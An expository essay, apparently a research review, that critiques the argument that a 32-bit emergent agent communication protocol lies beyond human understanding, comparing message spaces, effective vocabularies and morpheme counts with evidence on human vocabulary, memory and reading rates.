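Listeners seem to manage with lower coverage than readers. Van Zeeland and Schmitt (2013) played four short stories containing invented words to 36 native speakers and 40 learners of English. The learners answered an average of 9.62 out of ten questions correctly at 100% coverage, 8.22 at 98%, 7.65 at 95% and 7.35 at 90%. Van Zeeland and Schmitt recommended 95% because individual scores varied more at 90%. The conditions were easy, since the stories were informal anecdotes and everyone heard them twice. Giordano (2021),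 in *Lexical coverage in dialogue listening*, found that 44 Japanese students could also follow dialogues at 90% coverage, though some of the topics may have been more familiar to them than others.

Pictures reduce the need for vocabulary further. Durbahn and colleagues showed clips from a nature documentary to 76 learners and 40 native speakers. Even when one word in five was invented, 55 of the learners and 25 of the native speakers answered at least 10 of 14 questions correctly. Half the questions drew on the pictures as well as the words.

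A listener needs a much smaller vocabulary at a lower threshold. The table gives approximate figures for speech, based on Nation's counts, and the equivalent length of a bit-string message.

| Coverage accepted | Word families needed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 6,000 to 7,000 | 12.6 to 12.8 |
| 95% | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 11.0 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 10.0 |

The right coverage threshold for an agent language depends on why someone wants to read it. Someone who only wants a rough idea of what the agents are doing can tolerate many unknown messages, but someone watching for a rare warning can't rely on coverage at all, because understanding a message that agents almost never send barely raises coverage.

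### The choice of word families

Nation's estimate also depends on his choice of unit, the word family. His families are large because he allows more than 80 prefixes and suffixes, and he notes that learners whose word families are smaller would need to know more families.

The first 6,000 families on his lists contain about 28,000 word forms, and the first 7,000 contain about 31,400. Giving each form its own bit-string would take 14.8 to 14.9 bits, about two more than giving one to each family. These counts overstate how many forms a listener needs, since the lists include rare ones such as *internationalisms*. Counting lemmas in order of frequency leaves out many of these rare forms. Kaneko cites a study in which 95% coverage of a practice test took either 4,000 families or 4,719 lemmas, although the two figures come from different word lists.

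Researchers disagree about which unit is best for counting words. Nation defends word families for reading and listening, citing evidence that native speakers recognise the relatives of words they know. He thinks lemmas are the largest sensible unit for speaking and writing. He concedes that most learners are less able to recognise related words, which is why critics of word families prefer smaller units for learners in general.

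Webb points out that Nation's figures refer to the most common word families, whereas people learn some rare words before they have learned all the common ones. A person who knows 7,000 families therefore has less coverage than someone who knows the 7,000 most common. The same problem arises if we count in other units.

### What the listener already knows

A listener needs more than vocabulary. Webb reports that some readers who knew every word in a text scored as low as 7 out of 30 on questions about it. He also describes a study of 75 test passages and 6,380 test-takers, in which the proportion of common words in a passage had little or no correlation with how well people understood it.

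In the experiments with invented words, participants could draw on everything else they knew about English. Someone who hears that the dog barked at the *plonter*, who dropped the parcel, can tell from the grammar that *plonter* is a noun and from *who* that it is probably a person. Anyone familiar with dogs and parcels might then guess a postman. Durbahn and colleagues made such guesses easier by choosing invented words whose part of speech was easy to identify.

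Guessing can make up for many unknown words, but it works better when there are fewer of them. In a small study that Webb describes, learners correctly guessed 80% of the unknown words at 95% coverage, which in effect raised their coverage to about 99%. At 90% coverage they guessed only 52%, which raised it to about 95%.

Knowing the subject helps too. Durbahn and colleagues describe an experiment in which familiarity with the topic affected comprehension more than coverage did, although coverage ranged only from 96% to 100%.

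A person starting to study an agent language has no known words to help them guess the rest. They don't know its grammar, or whether it has any, and the agents may respond to features of their surroundings that a person would never notice. The agents' designer knows what they can observe and what earns them a reward, which narrows down what the messages could be about. But this is far less than a learner of English knows after the first few thousand words, so 7,000 messages may not be enough to follow the agents, even though 7,000 word families are enough to follow English.

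Unknown items would also reduce comprehension more in some agent languages than in English. A listener with 95% coverage of English misses about one word in a sentence of 20 and can often work out its meaning from the rest. If each message in a holistic code is a single item, a reader with 95% coverage misses one whole message in 20 and can only infer its meaning from the situation and the neighbouring messages.

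Finally, coverage depends on how often speakers use each word, so the figure of 6,000 to 7,000 can't be compared with a count of possible messages. Suppose two codes each allow 10,000 messages. If agents send every message in the first code equally often, a person must learn 9,500 of them to reach 95% coverage. If 100 messages make up 95% of what agents send in the second code, a person needs to learn only those 100. We therefore can't work out how many messages a person would have to learn from Li and colleagues' count of 4.3 billion possible messages.

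## What the vocabulary of an agent language is

The argument's first premise is that the 32-bit protocol has about 4.3 billion words. That number is the size of the message space, which includes every string the format permits. The English figures of 20,000 and 6,000 to 7,000 count only words that people know or need, not every string of letters English could have used. There are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, whereas Brysbaert and colleagues' list of English lemmas has 61,800 entries of all lengths.

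### Four ways to count a vocabulary

Part of the confusion comes from terminology, because many papers use "word" and "symbol" interchangeably, as Peters and colleagues observe. They define symbols as letter-like units with no meaning by themselves, words as meaningful units made of symbols, and messages as made of words. The 32-bit channel has two words if every symbol counts as a word, as in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, and 4.3 billion if every complete bit-string does, as in Li and colleagues' count. Under Peters and colleagues' definition, the number is unknown until someone finds out which strings of bits carry meaning.

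"Vocabulary size" can refer to at least four quantities. In the table, *V* is the number of symbols and *T* is the length of a message.

| Quantity | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Symbols available | *V*, the number of different symbols in the fixed set |
| Message space | *V*^*T* if every message has exactly *T* symbols; *V* + *V*^2 + … + *V*^*T* if messages have between one and *T* |
| Used vocabulary | the number of different symbols or messages in a record of what trained agents sent |
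| Effective vocabulary | the number of items, taken from the most frequent down, that make up a chosen share of the record, such as 95% |

The designer fixes the available symbols and the message space before training starts. Finding the used and effective vocabularies requires a record of what the agents send. Suppose agents with ten available symbols send 100 one-symbol messages: 60 As, 25 Bs, 11 Cs, three Ds and one E. Their used vocabulary is five symbols. Their effective vocabulary at 95% is three, because A, B and C make up 96 of the 100 messages. A longer record might include a sixth symbol, so the used vocabulary tends to grow with the length of the record, while the effective vocabulary is more stable.

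Effective vocabulary is also the closest of the four to lexical coverage, since it is the number of items a person would need to learn in order to know 95% of what the agents send. The nearest figure for spoken English is Nation's 3,000 word families.

### The messages in Pulling Levers

In Pulling Levers, the task that prompted the remark about human cognition, the used vocabulary of a trained team can be no larger than the number of participants, which is 20, or 100 in a second version. Each round involves five agents drawn at random from this pool. An agent observes only its own identity number. Its network, a copy of the one all participants use, turns that number into a 32-bit message, choosing each bit by arg max rather than at random. Participant 7 therefore sends the same message in every round, no matter who else is playing.

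So 20 participants can send at most 20 different messages, and 100 participants at most 100. This limit is an inference from the set-up, since Li and colleagues do not report how many different messages their agents sent. It applies only after training, because a participant's message can change while the network is learning.

| 32-bit messages in Pulling Levers | 20 participants | 100 participants |
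|---|---|---|
| Symbols available | 2 | 2 |
| Message space | 4,294,967,296 | 4,294,967,296 |
| Used vocabulary | at most 20 | at most 100 |
| Effective vocabulary at 95% | at most 19 | at most 95 |

A complete dictionary for the smaller team would fit on one page. It would list 20 strings, each next to the number of the participant who sends it.

Li and colleagues place their one-hot vocabularies within the human range and the 32-bit vocabulary outside it. But a person might have to learn equally many messages in either format, because twenty participants can send at most 20 different messages whether they use 32-bit messages or one-hot messages with 32 places.

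The ceiling is higher in the other two tasks. In Predator-Prey, what an agent sees changes as it moves, so one agent can send many different messages. But four predators send only 200 messages in a 50-step episode, so sending each of the 4.3 billion strings once would take more than 21 million episodes. In Multi-Walker, the robots observe continuous physical measurements, so the number of possible observations sets no useful limit.

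Someone who learned all 20 strings in Pulling Levers might still miss some of what passes between the agents. A receiver's network gets a weighted sum of the messages, not the separate messages. If three agents send 10, 11 and 01, and the receiver gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its network gets 0.9 and 0.3, which match none of the four possible two-bit messages. The network also gets the weights themselves. These depend partly on what the other agents observe, so they could carry information that appears in no message. This is also an inference from the design, and Li and colleagues do not measure how much information the weights carry.

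### Why unused messages can still help

Five bits are enough to give each of 20 participants a different string, and seven are enough for 100. Yet 32-bit strings performed best among the discrete formats, possibly because an untrained network assigns strings more or less at random, and long random strings are rarely identical.

Eight bits give 256 possible strings. The second participant's string differs from the first's with probability 255/256, the third's differs from both with probability 254/256, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities for all 20 participants gives 47%, so at least two participants share a string in 53% of cases.

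| Bits | Chance that some participants share a string, out of 20 | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | certain |
| 8 | 53% | over 99.99% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 32 | 1 in 23 million | 1 in 870,000 |

The team can't reliably send participants who share a string to different levers, because anyone relying on the messages can't tell them apart. Training can separate them, but with 32 bits this would almost never be necessary.

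This probably isn't the whole explanation. A shared string does harm only when both participants play in the same round, and among five participants with random 8-bit strings, at least two share a string only about 4% of the time. For the team of 20, sharing is already rare at 16 bits, so 32 bits would help little more.

The weighted sum may also favour longer strings. With equal weights, the strings 01 and 10 add up to the same total as 00 and 11, so a receiver could not tell which pair was sent. Such coincidences are less likely with longer strings. Li and colleagues test neither explanation.

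In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) found that spare messages also helped a different kind of agent, the large language model. They had two copies of a model invent a code for eight objects, which were red or blue, circular or square, and small or large. In each of 200 rounds, the sender saw four of the objects and described one of them in two or three arbitrary symbols. The receiver saw the same four objects and had to pick the one described.

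Coordination was fragile with eight possible messages, exactly one for each object. Agents that could keep private notes did best with 25 possible messages, choosing correctly 87% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Agents that could consult only the last 20 rounds did worse once the message space became large. These agents reasoned about a record of past rounds and did not adjust their networks' weights, so the benefit of extra messages may have a different cause from the one in Pulling Levers. Still, this is a second case in which a message space several times larger than the number of things to describe helped agents agree on a code.

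### Messages compared with phrases

A bit-string is everything an agent sends at one time, so its closest human counterpart is a whole utterance. People can say far more than 4.3 billion things with a small vocabulary. A list of 2,000 words allows 8 billion three-word sequences, and a person who knows the 2,000 most common word families can follow about 90% of the running words in speech.

Most of those 8 billion strings are nonsense. But there are 16 trillion four-word strings, and if just one in every 3,700 or so makes sense, English has more four-word utterances than the 32-bit format has messages. People can understand utterances they have never heard because they know the words and how to combine them, so a large message space doesn't by itself make a language impossible for humans to understand.

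How much a person would have to learn depends on how the 32 bits carry meaning. If each bit encoded the answer to a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether the sender can see prey, a person who learned 32 distinctions could read every message. If the code were holistic, meaning that only whole strings had meanings, and agents used all the strings, the person would have to learn 4.3 billion separate meanings. Many codes would fall between these extremes, with meanings attached to groups of bits.

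| How the bits carry meaning | Meanings to learn |
|---|---|
| 32 separate bits | 64, two for each of 32 distinctions |
| 8 groups of 4 bits | 128 |
| 4 groups of 8 bits | 1,024 |
| 2 groups of 16 bits | 131,072 |
| 1 group of 32 bits | 4,294,967,296 |

All five codes have the same message space. The code with four groups has far fewer meanings than the number of words a typical adult knows, while the code with two groups has more than the estimates for native speakers in every unit that Brysbaert and colleagues used. The code in Pulling Levers is probably holistic, because an agent there has only an arbitrary identity number to describe, but it would have at most 20 or 100 entries.

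### How much of the message space agents use

Agents often use much less of a channel than it allows. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) measured this with entropy, which expresses in bits how unpredictable the messages are. If agents send eight different messages equally often, the entropy is three bits, because 2^3 is eight.

In one game, the sender saw an eight-bit number and the receiver saw only some of its bits. The sender sent one of 1,024 symbols, and the receiver then had to produce the whole number. The sender could have given each of the 256 possible numbers its own symbol, for an entropy of eight bits. But if the receiver lacked only three bits, eight symbols were enough.

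After training, entropy stayed close to the minimum the game required. It rose when the researchers hid more bits from the receiver, although the sender saw the same numbers throughout. The pattern was much the same with 256 or 4,096 symbols available. It also appeared in a game where agents sorted pictures of two-digit numbers into two to 100 classes.

These results suggest that what agents send depends more on the task than on the number of available symbols. Kharitonov and colleagues excluded unsuccessful runs, so the results apply only to teams that learned to play well, and one of the training methods succeeded only about 20% of the time. Entropy was further above the minimum when agents could send several symbols in a row and the message space grew. A 32-bit string resembles such a sequence, so agents that send 32-bit strings may be less economical than those that send single symbols.

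Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small used vocabulary either. If agents sent one message 95% of the time and divided the other 5% evenly among 1,000 others, the entropy would be only about 0.8 bits, but the used vocabulary would be 1,001 messages.

Agents can also vary their messages without communicating anything. When the receiver in the number game already knew all eight bits, the sender's symbols still varied from number to number. Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled the messages so that the receiver got symbols meant for other numbers, and its performance barely changed. A dictionary compiled from a record of that game would list many differences between symbols, but those differences barely affected the receiver.

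*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) measures effective vocabulary directly. Its agents used single symbols to pick out one image from a group. In populations of ten agents that took turns speaking and listening, with 100 symbols available, the effective vocabulary at 95% was about four symbols for one collection of everyday photographs, nine for patches of colour, 33 for another collection of photographs and 36 for celebrity faces. The differences reflect the game as well as the images, since agents chose from two images in the first photograph collection but from ten in the second and in the celebrity faces.

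For the celebrity faces, the researchers also varied the number of available symbols from two to 500. When the agents had two, five or ten symbols, they used them all and often failed. When they had 35 or more, their effective vocabulary stayed between 31 and 35 in these runs, even with 500 symbols available.

In a second model, where half the agents only spoke and half only listened, the number of available symbols did affect the number used. The effective vocabulary rose from 30 symbols when 35 were available to 64 when 500 were, a much smaller increase than the increase in available symbols.

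With 500 symbols available, two speakers in this second model chose the same symbol for the same scene only about 6% of the time, and listeners adapted to each speaker's habits. A person might therefore have to learn each of the five speakers' symbols separately, which could require up to 320 entries for a vocabulary of 64. In the model where agents took turns, they agreed over 81% of the time, so a single dictionary would come much closer to working for all of them.

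Vocabulary can also shrink during training, so its measured size depends on when the signals are counted. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) reports an experiment with three agents in which the average number of signals in use fell from 4.9 after 100 episodes to 2.3 after 5,000, while the average reward rose from 0.36 to 0.96.

Agents sometimes use fewer messages than they would need to describe everything unambiguously. In one of Talebirad and colleagues' experiments, agents had 27 possible messages for eight objects. When agents could consult only recent rounds, an average of 75% of the objects shared their usual message with at least one other object, so there were at most five different usual messages on average. The receiver still chose correctly 66% of the time, partly because it saw only four objects and could often rule out a message's other possible meanings. A person who knew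 only the message could not always tell which object the sender meant.

Some agent languages have larger vocabularies. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) tried hundreds of settings for a signalling game to see which agent languages would best prepare a language model to learn human languages. The best languages had about 10,000 symbols available, of which the agents used around 1,000. The best single setting had 9,721 symbols and messages 16 symbols long, so the number of possible messages has 64 digits. But the game had only about 363 million possible objects, so a sender that always describes an object the same way can send at most that many different messages.

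Such large symbol sets are unusual. Boldt and Mortensen report that only one of eight environments in their earlier survey had more than 70 symbols. They recommend larger sets because a very small one can't reproduce the long tail of rare words found in human languages. By that standard, most agent languages have too few symbols to resemble human language.

### Finding words inside messages

Counting the symbols that agents use gives a vocabulary size only if each symbol works like a word. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) tested this by looking for morphemes, the smallest parts of a language that carry meaning, such as *walk* and *-ed* in *walked*. The paper's program, CSAR, starts with a collection of messages paired with their meanings. It counts how often each string of symbols occurs with each meaning, selects the pair with the strongest statistical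 association, removes that pair from the collection, and repeats with what remains.

In one agent language, the program matched the string 7 7 with "not blue" and 3 12 3 with "blue or yellow". A person who looked up 7, 3 and 12 separately might miss both meanings. In the five agent languages the researchers analysed, morphemes averaged between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols, so they warn against assuming that each symbol is a word.

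Each of the five languages had 32 available symbols and a maximum message length of eight or ten symbols. The table compares CSAR's results with those of Morfessor, an older program that looks for recurring strings without any information about their meanings.

| What the agents described | Morphemes found by CSAR | Average symbols per morpheme in CSAR | Units found by Morfessor |
|---|---|---|---|
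| Objects with four attributes | 223 | 3.1 | 94 |
| Objects with eight yes-or-no features | 156 | 2.1 | 126 |
| A single picture | 1,124 | 1.8 | 2,898 |
| A set of pictures | 396 | 1.5 | 2,920 |
| A concept shared by different pictures | 351 | 1.9 | 1,565 |

CSAR's totals are far smaller than the message spaces, which contain at least a trillion messages, but most are several times the number of available symbols. They are also larger than an efficient compositional code would require. The objects in the first row had four attributes with four possible values each, so 16 morphemes could have described all 256 objects, yet the program found 223. Some of the excess comes from synonyms, and some probably comes from mistakes by the program, whose later matches are its least certain.

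The mistakes are hard to count because nobody knows the true morphemes of an agent language. Boldt and Mortensen tested their program on artificial languages whose morphemes they had chosen. It scored 0.79 with exact matches only and 0.90 with partial credit for near matches, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false morphemes. It may do better or worse on languages that agents invent.

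Other methods look for word boundaries in the messages alone. One, based on an observation by the linguist Zellig Harris, treats a sudden rise in uncertainty about the next symbol as a sign of a boundary. For example, an English reader can be almost sure that *t* comes after *elephan*, but many letters could follow *elephant*. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) uses this method alongside byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly joins the two neighbouring units that most often occur together. Whoever runs byte-pair encoding chooses when to stop joining units, and this choice largely determines the size of the resulting vocabulary.

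Both methods can divide up messages that contain no words. *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023) points out that a program could find segments in randomly generated strings, though nobody would consider those segments meaningful words.

The choice of method can change the vocabulary count for an agent language as much as the choice of unit does for English. A typical 20-year-old's vocabulary is about six times larger when counted in word forms instead of word families. In the language of the agents that described sets of pictures, Morfessor found about seven times as many units as CSAR.

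## Whether vocabulary figures mark a limit of human cognition

The fourth premise is that the English figures mark the range of human cognition for vocabulary. But vocabulary surveys measure what people already know, not how much they could learn with time and a reason to, or how much they can handle at one moment as messages keep arriving. A native speaker might know 11,000 word families, be capable of learning many more, and still lose track of five unfamiliar messages sent at once.

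### Known vocabulary is not a ceiling

Data from Brysbaert and colleagues suggest that exposure limits vocabulary more than memory does. The number of lemmas people knew rose with age up to about 70, along much the same curve as the number of different words they were likely to have met. Growth did not level off near 20,000 words, as it should have if people had room for only about that many. The researchers estimate that someone who gets all their English from conversation has met about 84,000 different word forms by age 20 and 157,000 by 60. For someone who reads 16 hours a day, the estimates are 292,000 and 543,000. These totals include names and words the person never learns, and the evidence on age is indirect.

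Multilingual people provide further evidence. Nation and Waring report that many second-language learners reach the vocabulary of an educated native speaker, although most do not. A learner who reaches that level without forgetting their first language knows close to two native vocabularies, minus the words the languages share.

Nigel Richards, a New Zealander who plays competitive Scrabble, is an extreme case. *A New Zealander studied for a year* (Graham-McLay, 2024) reports that he won the French world title in 2015 after nine weeks with the word list, and the Spanish title in 2024 after a year. He speaks neither language. *How hard is it to conquer Scrabble in another language*, an article on a vocabulary website, puts the French list at 386,000 words. Learning all of them in nine weeks would mean learning more than 6,000 a day, though a player can win without knowing the whole list.

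Richards learned which strings of letters are valid, and Scrabble doesn't require players to know what the strings mean. Someone who did the same with an agent language could tell valid messages from invalid ones but couldn't interpret any of them. Richards's skill also might not carry over to bit-strings. *Testing the Limits of Skill Transfer for Scrabble Experts* (van Hees, Pexman and colleagues, 2016) compared 19 Scrabble experts with 19 other people at judging whether any symbol appeared twice in a string of five unfamiliar symbols. The experts were no faster or more accurate. The task tested perception and short-term memory, not learning, so the result is only weak evidence that the experts' advantage depends on familiar letters.

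### Memory for pictures, words and nonsense

People can also remember far more pictures than one might expect from the vocabulary figures. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. He then gave them 160 pairs, each with one photograph from the set and one new one, and asked which looked more familiar. They made an average of 27.2 errors. A person who guesses is right half the time, so 27.2 errors implies about 54.4 guesses. That leaves 105.6 pairs, or 66%, in which the students recognised the photograph, which is equivalent to about 6,600 photographs from the whole set.

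Standing also varied the number of items and found no ceiling. When people saw ten times as many ordinary photographs, they remembered about 8.5 times as many, and the figure for words was nearly as high.

*Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) describes a more demanding test, in which people saw 2,500 objects for three seconds each. They could later identify the object they had seen with 92% accuracy when the alternative was a different kind of thing, and with 87% accuracy when it was the same object in another state or pose. Brady and colleagues calculate from these results that memory can represent at least 228,000 unique codes. This figure is an estimate from a model, not a count of things anyone remembered. The model assumes that the brain gives each item a random code and makes mistakes when two items share one,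 much as two participants in Pulling Levers might share a string.

However, memory for pictures probably overstates how well people would remember agent messages. In another of Standing's experiments, people saw or heard 200 items once each, and how well they remembered them depended heavily on the material.

| Material shown, 200 items | Items recognised (estimate) | Items recalled unaided |
|---|---|---|
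| Photographs | 175 | 52 |
| Written words | 135 | 25 |
| Nonsense syllables | 49 | 11 |

A bit-string is closer to a nonsense syllable than to a photograph, and probably harder to remember, because every string consists of the same two digits. A reader must also remember what each string means, not just recognise it. Chinese characters may be a better guide, since learners must attach a meaning to each. *A Comparative Study of Three Measurement Methods of Chinese Character Recognition* describes an official syllabus that lists 3,000 characters for foreign learners. But that number is a teaching target, and many characters share parts that make them easier to learn.

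### Why four billion codes are still too many

The vocabulary figures do not mark a limit, but there must be one, and a holistic code that used all 4.3 billion strings would exceed it. Seeing each string once, at one a second, would take 136 years, which is longer than a lifetime. One second is a reasonable viewing time, since Standing, Conezio and Haber found in *Perception and memory for pictures* that people remembered photographs nearly as well after one second as after ten.

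Even the imaginary record reader described by Brysbaert and colleagues, who gets through 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day, would need about 41 years to see each of 4.3 billion items once, assuming a bit-string is as quick to read as a word. Seeing each item 12 times, which is roughly what researchers consider necessary for learning a word from reading, would take 490 years. The code would also have about 11,000 times as many entries as the French Scrabble list.

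Li and colleagues are right that such a code would be beyond people, but this is because human lives are too short, not because of the size of an English speaker's vocabulary.

### How long a smaller code would take to learn

Comparing codes of a few thousand symbols with human vocabulary can make them seem easier to learn than they are. A code with just under 20,000 symbols falls within the range that Li and colleagues describe, but native speakers would take about two decades to learn that many word families at Nation and Waring's rate of 1,000 a year. Brysbaert and colleagues' estimates imply a slower rate, about 620 a year between the ages of two and 20.

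Adults can learn words faster. Nation and Waring describe a study of 53 European students who learned words at a rate of nearly 2,500 a year during six months abroad. The table applies both rates to codes of different sizes.

| Separate items to learn | At 1,000 a year | At 2,500 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2,000 | 2 years | 10 months |
| 7,000 | 7 years | 3 years |
| 20,000 | 20 years | 8 years |
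| 4,294,967,296 | 4.3 million years | 1.7 million years |

These times are rough. The students already knew a lot of English and heard it all day, while someone learning an agent language would start from nothing, but a researcher could study full-time from a list. Nation and Waring point to many studies in which people learned words quickly from cards, and know of none in which learning from context worked better. They regard cards as a first stage, after which learners need to meet the words in use. To make cards for an agent language, someone would first have to work out what the messages mean.

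A person learning at the faster rate for 50 years would learn 125,000 items, slightly fewer than the 131,072 strings of a 17-bit code. Li and colleagues' figure of 20,000 implies a limit of 14.3 bits, which is less than three bits lower. But few people would spend 50 years learning a code, or even the eight years that 20,000 items would take. Agents trained separately also tend to develop different codes, so retraining a team from scratch could make years of study useless.

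Learners also need to meet each item often enough to remember it. Nation calculated in *How much input do you need to learn the most frequent 9,000 words?* how much fiction a person would have to read to meet words at each frequency level an average of 12 times. The second thousand word families required about 171,000 running words, or two novels, and the ninth thousand required nearly three million, or 25 novels. To read that much in a year, at 200 words a minute for 40 weeks, a person would need 21 minutes a week for the second thousand and more than six hours a week for the ninth. Even then, 195 of the 1,000 families at the ninth level never appeared in the novels.

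Rare messages would cause the same difficulty in an agent language. Suppose a code has 10,000 messages and agents send them all equally often. A person would have to read 120,000 messages to see each one 12 times on average. If 100 messages instead make up 95% of what agents send, the other 9,900 share the remaining 5%, and a person would have to read about 2.4 million messages to see each of those 12 times on average. A researcher can shorten the work by searching a log for examples of each rare message, if the log is long enough to contain them.

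### Reading messages as they arrive

Someone who has learned a code may still be unable to follow it in real time. One obstacle is the limit of working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. Quirk, Adam and Vogel (2020), in *No Evidence for an Object Working Memory Capacity Benefit*, report that people can hold only three or four simple visual items at once, and that more time to look at them doesn't raise the number. In Pulling Levers, five agents broadcast in every round, so a person following the exchange would have to keep track of messages from all five.

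People sometimes seem to hold more items in working memory when the items are meaningful objects, but Park and Awh (2025), in *Contributions from Long-Term Memory Explain Superior Visual Working Memory Performance*, found that this advantage disappeared when the same objects kept recurring, as agents' messages do. Practice may help more. According to *Visual memory*, a 2026 review, skilled chess players and musicians draw on long-term memory to support working memory. A reader who knew an agent language well might similarly recognise a familiar combination of five messages as a single item.

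Time is another obstacle. Researchers measure rates of communication in bits per second, counting only what the receiver could not have predicted. Speech carries about 39 bits a second across 17 languages, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) puts English conversation at about 13, because listeners can predict much of it from context. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour in general runs at about 10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) illustrates their measure with typing, where the choice of key counts as information but the force of the keystroke does not, because it doesn't change the text.

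At these rates, a person would take between 0.8 and 3.2 seconds to read a message of 32 unpredictable bits. The four predators in Predator-Prey send 200 messages in a 50-step episode. Reading them all would take almost three minutes at the rate of speech and nearly 11 minutes at 10 bits a second, if each carried 32 unpredictable bits. None of the three figures is a measured limit on reading, and critics object that the lowest applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. That objection doesn't affect the estimate here, because reading an unfamiliar code is deliberate thought.

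The length of a string matters less than how predictable it is. When any of 20 participants in Pulling Levers is equally likely to be the sender, a message carries 4.3 bits, even if the agents write it with 32 digits. Someone who knew the code and had an easy way to tell the strings apart could in principle take in that much information in less than half a second.

### How many concepts people can use at once

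A code in which each bit answers a separate yes-or-no question would be easy to learn because it has only 32 distinctions, but the reader would have to consider 32 answers in every message. Research on explanations of image-recognition systems suggests that 32 is a lot. Some of these explanations describe a system's decision using concepts, such as whether a picture contains a bed or a stove, and the systems that generate them may draw on more than a thousand concepts.

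In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can cope with, using 125 participants recruited online. Most saw pictures with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, marked which concepts were present, and guessed which of four types of scene the system had chosen. The rest saw example pictures instead of concepts.

| What participants used | Concepts present that they recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
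|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers calculated the predictions for the concept groups from the concepts that participants had marked.

Longer lists of concepts made people slower and less accurate at recognising the concepts, but hardly affected the predictions. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, partly because of what participants said they preferred. When offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, along with how often each would be correct, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, so the experiment didn't find a point at which people could no longer cope.

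Later work has treated the number as more definite than that. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes 32 as a strict upper bound and 8 as the number with the highest accuracy, but does not test people again. The comparison with agent messages is also inexact, because participants had to find the concepts in a picture, whereas someone reading a bit-string sees each answer directly.

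Even so, a code that is easy to learn can be slow to read. Dividing the 32 bits into four groups of eight would raise the number of meanings to learn from 64 to 1,024, but reduce the items in each message from 32 to four, about as many as working memory can hold. Vocabulary size alone doesn't determine which code would suit a person better.

### Whether people would need new words

Comparing an agent language with the words people already know also assumes that human vocabulary is fixed. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will have to extend it. Their premise is that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts. If a machine's concept matches no human word, people who use the nearest word may assume that it means the same thing as the machine's concept. With a new word, they are more likely to remember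 that they still have to find out what it means, and they can combine it with words they already know.

On this view, a useful new word is neither too specific nor too general. People would almost never use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word as broad as *thing* would convey very little. By this standard, separate words for each of 4.3 billion strings would be useless even to someone who could remember them all.

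Hewitt and colleagues' best evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles. The researchers chose such strong players because they were more likely to grasp the concepts, so weaker players might not have learned them.

Most of their own experiments instead teach human concepts to a language model. In the one exception, they trained a new word to stand for answers that the model, Gemma, rates as good. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The word affected Gemma's answers, but the experiment did not test whether people came to understand Gemma's standard for a good answer.

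One objection is that people can describe an unfamiliar concept with a longer combination of existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may always be possible, but reply that it would be cumbersome, like describing a house every time instead of saying *house*. The difference could determine whether someone reading messages live can follow them, because a familiar name takes up much less working memory than a long description.

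Some agent languages can be translated into English without new words. Each string in Pulling Levers stands for a participant, so "participant 7" is a good translation. But agents that respond to features of their surroundings that people never notice may send messages with no short English equivalent. People could find 50 such messages harder to learn than 500 that stand for familiar things.

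## How vocabulary size relates to whether symbols have recognisable meanings

The fifth premise, that people can interpret a language if its vocabulary is within the human range and can't if it is larger, has counterexamples in both directions. Agents have developed codes with 100 symbols or fewer in which the symbols don't seem to stand for any kind of object, and people easily read text that language models assemble from about 200,000 units. Vocabulary size affects how agents use their symbols, but it should be compared with the number of things they need to describe rather than with human vocabularies.

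### Small vocabularies with obscure meanings

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni designed a game in which a sender sees two photographs and sends one symbol to tell a receiver which is the target. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) tested whether the symbols come to mean things like "dog" and "car". They rebuilt the game with photographs from 463 categories and 100 available symbols, and after training the agents they replaced the photographs with random noise. If the symbols named objects, the agents should have done no better than chance (50%), because noise contains no objects. They identified the target 95% of the time.

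In a harder version, the two agents saw different photographs of the same kinds of object. The sender might see one beaver and the receiver another, which should have encouraged them to name the kinds. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded, and the best agents from this version still chose correctly 87% of the time when tested on noise. The same patterns appeared with vocabularies of two to 1,000 symbols.

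Bouchacourt and Baroni also measured how similar photographs were before and after the sender's network processed them. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. The sender's and receiver's similarities were almost perfectly correlated with each other (0.98), but much less correlated with the original similarities (0.33).

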